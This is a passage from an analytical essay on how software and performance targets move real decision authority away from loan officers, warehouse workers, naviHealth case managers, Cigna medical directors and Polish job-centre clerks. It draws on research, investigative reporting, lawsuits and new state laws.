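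The mechanism works the same way whether an officer dislikes migrants or correctly believes that they default slightly more often. In both cases, a small difference between groups grows when she is busy, because it also determines whose applications she reads.

Huang and colleagues stress that this may be the best an officer can do for the bank in the time she has. They had no repayment records, so they cannot say how many rejected applicants would have repaid. They report that a large share of rejected lower-status applicants had better credit quality than the median approved higher-status applicant. This suggests that closer reading would have changed some decisions, although the officers may have known things that the measures did not capture.

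The bank also did not disclose exactly how its program assigns files, so the case for treating assignments as random rests on the checks described above. But a hidden flaw could produce these results only if the program sent busy officers weaker lower-status applicants without also sending them weaker higher-status ones, which seems unlikely.

Every officer kept her formal authority, but on busy days the labels determined more of the decisions. Branch staff had verified those labels, so some of the real authority over lower-status applicants passed to people who had no right to approve or reject anyone.

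With a scoring tool, a busy officer could have relied on its recommendation instead of the labels. Huang and colleagues think that automated underwriting, which is not constrained by limited attention, may improve access for lower-status borrowers, but they say its overall effect on who gets credit is unclear. If the tool weighed a migrant's clean repayment record, it would help him on days when nobody had time to read it. But if it had been trained on the officers' past decisions, it would also have learned from the applications they rejected without reading.

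The bank could also have got more careful reading from the same staff. Huang and colleagues argue that it probably harmed itself by distributing files unevenly, and the invented figures above show how this can happen. Two officers with 60 files each can check 37 apiece, or 74 in total. If one gets 20 files and the other 100, the first checks all 20 and then has nothing to do, while the second checks 27, which makes 47. Neither officer can correct the imbalance.

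### Three phases at a logistics firm

Someone at the bank decided how many officers would handle applications and how the program would distribute applications among them, but Huang and colleagues take these choices as given. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied how people inside a company make such choices. They observed a logistics company based in Germany, with more than 10,000 employees, using software from a firm of about 50 people in 2022. They call the logistics company LogisticsCorp and the software firm AnalyticsTech.

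Workers wear sensors, and engineers install others around the site. The software recognises movements such as walking, bending and lifting, calculates walking distances and waiting times, and identifies bottlenecks. Previously, engineers mainly estimated how long a task should take by adding up standard times for basic movements. Warehouse workers don't decide cases as loan officers do, but they also have to keep up a pace, which managers can set using the software's figures. Krzywdzinski and colleagues divide the process into setting goals, producing data and analysing data.

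The project began with central production management, the headquarters department that sets standards and compares sites. Its head wanted to replace gut feeling with data and had no particular savings in mind at first. Local managers might have resisted a tool that let headquarters compare them, so the department had to show them that the tool would also give them useful suggestions. It also had to win over the works council, which represents employees, because German law requires the council's approval for technology that can monitor performance.

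The council's IT committee examined the software, and four sites tested it with the consent of their own councils. Management and the councils then signed an agreement that let workers refuse to take part, required the data to be anonymous, and barred managers from using the software to monitor individuals or record anyone during breaks. AnalyticsTech's software can monitor workers in real time, but the agreement forbids this.

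Even so, the best sites' figures would eventually become targets for the others. The software also recorded how the best sites had achieved those figures, so the others could copy their methods.

In the second phase, process engineers and local managers chose what to measure at each site. They surveyed workers about awkward workstations, faulty machines and waiting times, and watched the work before deciding who should wear sensors. Workers had the most power during the two weeks of measurement, because the data depended on their cooperation. Process engineers reported that workers who distrusted a measurement left the sensors off, removed them from their positions or deliberately worked more slowly.

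Management therefore made an effort to reassure workers that it would not monitor individuals or cut jobs, but they still called themselves "lab rats". Most went along with the measurement because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, without really understanding what it was for.

Once the engineers had the data, they no longer needed the workers. In the third phase, data scientists turned the measurements into as many as 500 charts per project. Process engineers at headquarters searched the charts for problems and worked with local managers to propose changes, such as new layouts to shorten walking distances, packaging machines where work piled up, and new racks where people had to bend too much. Workers took no part, and the company held no workshops for them to discuss improvements with management.

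| Phase | Who took part | What workers could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Headquarters, AnalyticsTech, local managers, works council | How managers may use the data, through the works council |
| Producing data | Process engineers, data scientists, local managers, workers | Which problems the engineers heard about, and whether the measurements were usable |
| Analysing data | Process engineers, data scientists, local managers | Nothing |

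The engineers benefited from the new system. One of them said that the software shows a process without evaluating it, and that finding an improvement takes experience. They knew that measurements could be wrong and looked for implausible results. So the people who used the tool to make decisions had the time and knowledge to disagree with its results, and the data scientists worked for them. Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that knowledge moved to headquarters even though managers had not set out to control workers more closely. This shift is close to the deskilling that Braverman described.

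Krzywdzinski and colleagues have weaker evidence for that loss than for their account of the negotiations. The company had no improvement workshops, so they cannot show that the software replaced any. Their 16 interviews were with managers, engineers and data scientists, and they learned workers' views from informal conversations and meetings during a two-day visit to one site. They treat the wider claim, that such software will weaken worker involvement elsewhere, as a hypothesis for others to test. But they add that AnalyticsTech's managers could not point them to any customer that used the software to give workers more say.

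### What the works council could bargain over

The loan officers had to accept their pace as given. They could decide which files to read and how late to stay, but the program could not take their objections into account. At LogisticsCorp, people negotiated over the system before it produced any figures, and a group of workers who distrusted it could spoil two weeks of measurement.

The negotiations covered much less than pace itself, though. Krzywdzinski and colleagues credit them with steering management away from individual monitoring, job cuts and higher performance targets. The last of these is hard to reconcile with the plan to turn the best sites' figures into targets for the rest. Anonymous data protects a packer from a personal quota, but his site manager still has a figure to reach, and might reach it with better racks or by asking everyone to work faster. The researchers did not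 measure the pace of work before and after, so it is unclear which happened. The works council secured a limit on how managers could use the data, but neither it nor the workers took part when engineers and managers decided what the figures meant.

Workers could refuse to cooperate only until the two weeks were over, so they had to secure any say over the targets in the agreement beforehand. Krzywdzinski and colleagues advise employee representatives to press for a role in using such systems, as well as for data protection and limits on monitoring.

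Workers at other workplaces with strong unions have not always won as much as LogisticsCorp's works council did. Cox and Oosterwijk (2024), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, compiled case studies from Finland, Sweden and Norway, based on 47 interviews, focus groups and site visits. They found that employers often introduced algorithmic management systems without adequately involving workers. Automated schedules left some drivers too little time for basic needs. Employers in Norwegian finance and Swedish retail tracked individual performance, which LogisticsCorp's agreement forbids, and this made colleagues compete with one another. The studies drew on trade unionists and union-affiliated workers, who may be more likely than others to report problems, so they are better evidence that these problems occur than of how common they are.

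A works council at the invented bank could bargain over how the supervisor counts the officer's work. If the quota credited her with 25 minutes for an override, 10 for a check that ended in agreement and 2 for an acceptance, she would no longer fall behind by disagreeing with the tool. But checking all 120 files takes 1,200 minutes and she would still have only 420, so the bank would need almost three officers where it now has one.

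## naviHealth case managers and the length-of-stay target

A quota for finished files rewards a loan officer for agreeing with her tool, even if nobody intended this. At naviHealth, an American company that reviews nursing-home stays for health insurers, managers set staff a length-of-stay target measured against the tool's prediction.

### Who pays for the nursing home

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. About half of those eligible get it through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare's benefits under contract with the government. A patient who leaves hospital after a stroke or a broken hip may go to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay, as long as the patient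 needs skilled care every day. A Medicare Advantage insurer can review the stay while the patient is still there and stop paying.

Insurers had some reason to look closely at the length of nursing home stays, because the homes had for decades raised their profits by keeping patients as long as possible. But an insurer also saves money when a patient who still needs care goes home.

naviHealth does these reviews for insurers. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought it in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. UnitedHealth Group also owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, but naviHealth worked for Humana and many regional insurers too. According to the trade publication Becker’s, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024.

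UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the roles of care coordinators and medical directors. A care coordinator, whom former employees call a case manager, is usually a nurse or therapist who follows the patient through the stay and collects the medical records. She may approve more days but may not refuse them. If she cannot establish that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician who approves or denies payment. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays. They and 460 other coordinators refer cases to about 122 medical directors. A patient who loses coverage can appeal.

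### What nH Predict returns

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, investigated naviHealth in four articles in 2023, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. They drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former staff, most of whom spoke anonymously.

The tool is called nH Predict. A case manager enters the patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet. The software finds similar cases in a database of six million earlier patients and produces a six-page report that estimates how well the patient will function, how much therapy and help he will need, and how many days he will stay. The report also gives a target discharge date.

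The estimate describes how long similar patients stayed, which is different from how long they needed to stay. Some may have gone home early because their money ran out. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that the tool therefore learns the inequalities of the existing system. naviHealth had published no study of the accuracy of its predictions.

Several former employees nevertheless found the tool useful for understanding a patient's condition. Their objection was to what managers did with the date.

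### Within 3%, then within 1%

In 2022, naviHealth's managers expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length nH Predict estimated. For 2023, they narrowed the target to less than 1%. Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the additional days.

Frances Walter's case shows how little time these percentages represent. She was 85, lived alone, and had shattered her left shoulder. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes recorded that she could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help. For a stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about four hours, while one extra day is 6%.

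Nobody applied these targets to Walter. Her stay was in 2019, with an insurer called Security Health Plan, before the targets in the documents existed. naviHealth also measured them across a case manager's whole caseload. If *P* is each patient's predicted stay and *A* the actual one, the 2023 target requires

$$\sum A \le 1.01 \sum P$$

so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay 101 days in total. One of the case managers STAT interviewed had 27 patients. If nH Predict had estimated 16.6 days for each, the total would be 448 days, and the allowance would be about 13 days in 2022 and four and a half in 2023. She could give one patient four extra days. For a second patient to get the same, somebody else would have to leave early.

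The two years may not be strictly comparable. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. If the 2022 figure left them out, the new target could have been looser for some case managers. Counting short stays also means that a patient who returns to hospital after three days improves the figure.

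One case manager's caseload is too small for a 1% target. Suppose that nH Predict is right on average, and that individual stays vary around its estimates with a standard deviation of 8 days, a figure invented for illustration. The average stay for 27 patients would then vary by about 1.5 days between caseloads, or 9% of the estimate, and a case manager who does everything right would miss the target about 46% of the time. With 10,000 patients, chance alone would cause a miss only about 2% of the time. The target can therefore show that stays are getting longer across the whole company, but for one employee it mostly measures luck, unless she makes her patients' stays match the estimates.

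Managers appear to have expected her to do that. Former employees said supervisors asked them what they could have done differently to get a patient out by the predicted date. Supervisors also directed staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on that date. In one training document, case managers learned to answer a nursing home's objection by saying that the prediction was based on similar patients, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay.

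Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She blamed the lateness on her caseload. She also said a supervisor told her that too many of her patients appealed. An appeal adds several days to a stay even if the patient loses, which makes the target harder to meet.

Some overrides continued under the target. Managers showed staff in a presentation that a group of case managers had met the 1% target early in 2023 and gone over it by the summer. Some patients were evidently still staying longer than predicted, but the documents do not show how many case managers lost their jobs or bonuses for missing the target.

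### What the companies reply

UnitedHealth rejects the claim that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or rewards employees for doing so. It told STAT that medical directors base adverse decisions on Medicare's coverage criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal tied to a single measure. It said the tool is a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. Supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed it, the spokesperson said, but would not apply it to individual patients or judge an employee on it alone.

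In its court filing, UnitedHealth Group adds that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's case, though they remain responsible for the schedule. It says that only physicians deny coverage, and that they review each patient individually and do not rely on the tool. It has also offered documents to show that the physicians' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

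When policyholders sued Humana over nH Predict in December 2023, the company said in a statement reported by STAT that it uses various tools, including "augmented intelligence", to speed up and approve requests, and that only physician medical directors issue denials. It said it bases coverage decisions on patients' needs, clinicians' judgement and the government's guidelines. In the *Rule 26F Report* (2025), a joint filing in the same lawsuit, Humana calls the plaintiffs' allegations "categorically false". It says that it did not use nH Predict to make adverse decisions, and that physicians made them individually, based solely on Medicare's criteria.

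### Whose decision is a denial?

These replies concern formal authority. A physician issues every denial, and nothing in STAT's reporting contradicts that. Real authority depends on what happens before and after the case reaches the physician.

| Step | Who has formal authority | What influences the result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the stay | Nobody, since it is only an estimate | The database of earlier patients |
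| Choosing the review date | Case manager | The predicted discharge date and managers' instructions |
| Approving more days | Case manager | The patient's records and the cost to her of missing the target |
| Referring the case to a physician | Case manager | The same |
| Denying payment | Medical director | How much of the file he reads, and how he applies Medicare's criteria |
| Reversing a denial | An outside contractor or a judge | Whether the patient appeals |

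The target matters most at the third step. According to UnitedHealth, a case manager who believes a patient still qualifies can approve the extra days herself. Doing so uses up her margin, but referring the case does not. If 100 patients reach their predicted date, case managers approve 60 and refer 40, and physicians deny half of the referrals, then 20 patients lose coverage. If the target makes case managers more cautious, so that they approve 30 and refer 70, and physicians still deny half, then 35 patients lose coverage. The target has caused 15 more denials, even though physicians made all of the denials and none of them looked at the tool.

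The example assumes that physicians treat the additional cases like the others. But the additional cases would be the stronger ones, which case managers would previously have approved, so a physician who read them carefully should approve nearly all of them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the harm depends on the physician's *E*, the chance that he learns enough to form his own view, and if *E* is high, the target only delays an approval.

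There is some evidence that physicians did not always review cases carefully. In 2021, case managers complained that physicians were cutting off patients who needed more days of intravenous antibiotics, although staff had clearly recorded that the patients were not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company did not know of such complaints and trained physicians to read all the documents. The staffing figures don't settle the question. If all 1,500 coordinators had 27 patients each, there would be about 330 patients for each medical director, but directors see only the patients whom coordinators refer.

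In Walter's case, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that physicians do not rely on the tool. But it is one case, from before UnitedHealth owned the company, and a physician can cite a number without having based the decision on it.

Former employees also describe case managers as having less freedom than they have in UnitedHealth's account. They said they had to ask for extensions, and that physicians or managers refused most of their requests. If they are right, case managers had little formal authority to lose, and the target discouraged them from objecting. If UnitedHealth is right, case managers had considerable authority, and the target is a more likely explanation for why they did not use it.

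Records of stays could help show whether the predicted date influenced discharges. If case managers and physicians ended stays on clinical grounds alone, discharges should spread fairly smoothly around that date. A cluster on the date, like the American car loans that bunched just under the lender's limit, would suggest that the date itself had an influence. Neither STAT nor the companies have published such figures. Close agreement between predictions and stays would not show that the tool was accurate, since staff were working to make stays match the predictions.

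naviHealth also restricted discretion more openly. Until November 2023, its rules barred frontline staff from approving nursing care for most patients who already lived permanently in a nursing home. They had to send those requests to a physician. naviHealth said such cases were complex, and that it lifted the rules after finding that frontline staff could handle more of them. One employee told STAT that managers had tied staff's hands and were suddenly "giving us freedom to approve stuff". An explicit rule is at least easy to find and withdraw. A target leaves the written rights unchanged.

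Families mostly dealt with the case managers. Lynch recalled relatives screaming at her. She told them that a physician made the final decision. Like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone, she took the blame for decisions she only partly controlled.

### The 90% error rate

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit allege that the insurer used a model it knew "has a 90% error rate", according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). Such a figure can come from appeal outcomes, as in the parallel lawsuit against Humana. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood allege that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of appealed denials, and infer that the model is highly inaccurate. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

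The two figures are weak evidence about the denials that patients did not appeal. Of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, so 18 denials, or 0.18% of the total, would be known mistakes. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. Thousands of those could be wrong, because many of these patients are too ill to appeal, or only a few could be, if people mostly appeal when they have a strong case.

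The 0.2% is also the wrong number for these patients, because the complaint takes it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. In Medicare Advantage, outside contractors received more than 227,000 appeals against the ending of rehabilitation care in 2022, according to STAT. There is no matching total of denials from which to calculate an appeal rate.

Even a complete set of appeals would not measure the accuracy of the predicted number of days, because it would exclude every patient whose stay the insurer covered in full and would test the physician's denial instead of the prediction. The result can also depend on how far a patient pursues the case. Dolores Millam, who was insured by UnitedHealthcare, broke her leg in 2020, and nH Predict estimated a 15-day stay. She lost her first two appeals, stayed nearly three months, and then won before a judge, who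 ordered payment in full. A count of only the early appeals would have recorded the denial as correct.

In a 2024 report, a Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The insurer brought in a new reviewing company, new staff and the tool together, so the increase cannot be attributed to the tool alone. The higher rate also does not show how many denials were wrong.

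### Two lawsuits, and no finding yet on the tool

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and Barrows and Hagood sued Humana the following month. Both groups allege that the insurers used nH Predict in place of physicians, and both want to represent large numbers of other policyholders.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents promise that "clinical services staff" and physicians make coverage decisions, and the two claims concern whether the company kept that promise.

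UnitedHealth then argued that case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because case managers do not deny coverage. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March. She called documents about the case managers "directly relevant" and ordered the company to produce material on their evaluation, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. She declined to order the release of nH Predict's source code and data, and left open whether the company used the tool to make coverage decisions, which the parties can argue later.

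The latest ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, lets UnitedHealth amend its answer. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company was raising a "filed-rate" defence too late. This defence generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would alter a price a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs' experts have until 14 October 2026 to report.

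In August 2025, the judge in the Humana case, Rebecca Grady Jennings, allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). She dismissed other claims. The July *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gives the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond.

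At these early stages, judges decide whether the allegations would amount to a legal claim if they were true. None has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. The judges who ruled for Walter and Millam made a narrower finding, that those two patients' insurers had wrongly stopped paying.

The performance records that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce go back to before UnitedHealth's plans used the tool. If the company kept them consistently, experts could compare how often the same case managers extended stays before and after the target tightened.

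## Cigna's medical directors and batch-signed denials

UnitedHealth's defence in the nH Predict lawsuit is that a physician makes every denial. Physicians at Cigna, another of the largest American health insurers, also signed its denials, but they spent about a second on each one.

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". They used internal company records and interviews with former Cigna executives and doctors, several of whom spoke anonymously.

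### How a claim reached the signature

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna calls these doctors medical directors. Ordinarily, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director then decides. Former executives said this process could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small bills without checking them.

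Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010 to find savings, led a team that listed certain tests and procedures along with the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. When a bill arrives, software compares the procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, who signs such claims electronically in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took about 10 seconds. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

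In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then it had paid for the test regardless of the diagnosis, without looking at the patient's file. Company officials estimated that listing it would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They acknowledged in their presentation that this would create "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

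Before PXDX, Cigna paid every claim for this test automatically. With PXDX, it began refusing some of them automatically, so the system did not replace a careful medical review. The legal duty to have a doctor review denials had protected patients with small bills because a review cost more than the bill. That protection disappeared once a doctor could meet the duty, as Cigna understood it, by signing 50 claims at a time.

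The medical directors kept formal authority over each claim. But two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked basic information such as the patient's gender, so even a doctor who read one carefully would have learned little without opening the file. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E*, the probability that the person with formal authority is informed, was close to zero. Real authority belonged to the people who decided which tests went on the list and which diagnoses would justify them.

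### What an average of 1.2 seconds can hide

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests through PXDX in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In a follow-up article on a congressional inquiry, ProPublica said the figures came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PXDX cases.

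Neither article explains how the average was calculated. If it is total time divided by the number of claims, 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each come to 100 hours of doctors' time. That total would overstate the time spent reviewing claims if it included, for example, time when a batch was left open during a phone call.

The average also doesn't show how the time was divided among claims. If doctors signed 99% of the claims at the former doctor's speed, 0.2 seconds each, the other 3,000 could have had about 100 seconds each and the average would still be 1.2 seconds. But the total of 100 hours does limit how many claims could have had a proper review. If reading a file takes five minutes, 100 hours is enough for 1,200 files, or 0.4% of the total.

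Three medical directors issued most of the denials. One rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. At the average speed, the first would have spent about 40 hours on all 121,000, or about one working week of the two months. Her denials therefore do not show how carefully she handled her other cases.

Shepherd's ProPublica newsletter also describes pressure in other parts of the job. Debby Day, who worked at Cigna for nearly two decades, said her bosses pushed her to review cases too quickly and threatened to fire her if her numbers did not rise. Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it expects thorough and independent reviews.

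Speed alone does not show that the denials were wrong. If the diagnosis on the bill is accurate, a doctor could correctly refuse to pay for a cosmetic chemical peel in a second. Judging the doctors' contribution would require knowing how many flagged claims they decided to pay. The spreadsheet does not include that number because, according to the former doctors, its figures are total denials. The override rate for PXDX is therefore unknown, as is the quality of any overrides.

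### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) said in a July press release that media reports had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. According to its web page on the process, which Cigna spells PxDx, the system covers about 50 tests and procedures, including vitamin D screening and dermabrasion. It applies only after treatment, so Cigna says it cannot prevent anyone from receiving care. Cigna also says that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code, and that doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a denied test. Medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match and, according to Cigna, have no incentive to deny them.

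Some of this limits the harm PXDX could do, and the small sums involved make it less serious than ending a nursing-home stay. However, the 94% figure concerns claims that never reach a doctor. If the same percentage held in early 2022, 300,000 denials would imply about five million claims in two months, and software would have paid 4.7 million of those claims. That supports Cigna's statement that the system speeds up payment, but it doesn't show what a medical director does with the other 6%.

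On that point, Cigna's account conflicts with Muney's. In its motion to dismiss one of the lawsuits, Cigna (2024) called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" but relied on Muney's explanation there that PXDX cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. Muney also said in the article that doctors did not review those claims, and that making them do so would be an "administrative hassle".

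After publication, Cigna complained that ProPublica's article had presented refusals to pay as refusals of care and implied that Cigna used PXDX on every claim. ProPublica replied that it had said neither. Cigna also objected to the suggestion that the savings had boosted its profits, saying that they went to its clients, such as employers. ProPublica noted that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much it saved or passed on.

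Cigna also says that PXDX is not an algorithm and doesn't use artificial intelligence or machine learning. A computer scientist would call a rule that compares codes with a list an algorithm, but Cigna is right that it isn't a learning model. naviHealth's tool estimates a patient's length of stay from data on six million earlier patients, whereas PXDX looks up a pair of codes. Cigna publishes its coverage policies, so a medical director could understand the rule fully and still have no real authority over a claim she signs in a fraction of a second. An opaque model can make it harder for a person to disagree, as the German loan consultants found, but a person who doesn't look at the case won't disagree with a simple rule either.

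### The lawsuits

Policyholders began suing Cigna in 2023. The most informative ruling so far came in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, which Suzanne Kisting-Leung filed that July in federal court in California. She and the other plaintiffs belonged to employer health plans governed by ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits.

The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued it had kept this promise because the plaintiffs themselves said that doctors used PXDX to deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also let a claim under California law proceed, reasoning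 that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

Like the early rulings on nH Predict, this one made no finding about how Cigna's doctors had worked. Drozd narrowed the case by dismissing all the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. He also ruled that Kisting-Leung and two others could not challenge the use of PXDX. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PXDX denial produces a separate letter to the patient and that no such letters existed for these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a general difficulty for patients, who can rarely prove that an algorithm handled their claim if the insurer says it did not.

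In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used PXDX to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that it was an "algorithm". According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of evidence, and two named plaintiffs remain, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Cigna's last corporate witness is due to testify from 13 to 15 October 2026. The parties have asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to apply to represent a wider class, and the trial is currently scheduled for November 2027.

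The same witnesses are testifying for Snyder v. Cigna Group, a Connecticut case from November 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss that case too, arguing that it rested on a misleading article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). Andrew Sachs, a Nevada policyholder, filed a similar suit in Connecticut in March 2024, according to BenefitsPRO (2024).

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

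Before the PXDX reports, section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for reasons of medical necessity. The section specifies who must decide but not what the decision involves, so Cigna could argue that a doctor's signature was enough.

In 2024, California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying care for lack of medical necessity, and requires the clinician making the decision to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. It covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as artificial intelligence, so an insurer can't avoid the law by arguing that its system is only a matching rule. It also covers reviews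 done after treatment.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

| | What the clinician must do | Individual review required? | Minimum time | Possible check |
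|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1367.01(e) | Make the decision | Not in express terms | None | Who signed, and with what licence |
| California, SB 1120 | Consider the recommendation, history and circumstances | Yes, in effect | None | Whether the clinician opened the patient's records |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | Use independent medical judgement on each denial | Yes | None | Whether doctors sign in batches, and how often they reject the software's result |

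Maryland's law on group health plans requires company doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate each case. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

SB 1120 lets California's regulators inspect the software, but to see whether a clinician considered a patient's history, they would also need the insurer's logs of which files she opened and when she signed. Arizona's ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation is harder to check, because a doctor who glances at the diagnosis code can claim she didn't rely on the recommendation alone. An inspector could test whether doctors read the files by adding flagged claims whose files clearly justify payment and counting how many the doctors approve.

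A minimum time would be easy to audit, although a doctor could leave a file open and do something else. It would also be expensive. At five minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 25,000 hours, and Cigna would probably go back to paying many of the small bills unread. Drozd similarly said that requiring a clinician's review makes it likely that insurers will pay more claims, when he concluded that ERISA did not override California's rule.

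These state laws do not cover every patient, because states generally cannot apply their insurance laws to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company like Cigna only to administer the plan. The federal Department of Labor oversees those plans. One of its senior officials told ProPublica in 2023 that the reports were "very concerning".

### Two signed letters

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 because his doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by the medical director who rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second medical director upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside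 reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

The second refusal cited van Terheyden's records, so somebody had evidently looked at them, but it was still wrong. Individual review lets a doctor correct the software but does not guarantee that she will. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, so few would get even that review. Both letters carried the signature of a medical director, who had the authority to approve the claim, but only the reason given in the second letter showed that anyone had reviewed the case.

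## Employment clerks and the profiling of the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, clerks in Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people and ticked answers on a form, and software assigned each person one of three categories, or "profiles". The clerks supplied most of the answers behind the profile, whereas Cigna's medical directors saw a claim only after software had marked it for denial. The clerks could approve the profile or change it, but according to the records they almost never changed it.

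### Who makes policy at the counter

In 1969, the political scientist Michael Lipsky began to argue that the people who apply a policy also make it, an argument he set out fully in a 1980 book. He called these people, who include teachers, police officers, judges and caseworkers, street-level bureaucrats. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) lists three traits that Lipsky thought they share: they deal directly with citizens, they have discretion inside a bureaucracy, and their decisions can greatly affect people's lives. If a law promises the unemployed "appropriate" help, for example, caseworkers decide what is appropriate for each person, and thousands of such decisions make up the policy that people encounter.

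In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers move discretion from caseworkers to software designers, whom they called system-level bureaucrats. When software applies the rules, its designers settle in advance, for everyone, questions that caseworkers used to settle one person at a time. *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation* (Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt, 2020) reviews this argument alongside research that disagrees with it. One study it cites found that software fails to capture the informal part of an operator's decisions, so she continues to exercise discretion unseen.

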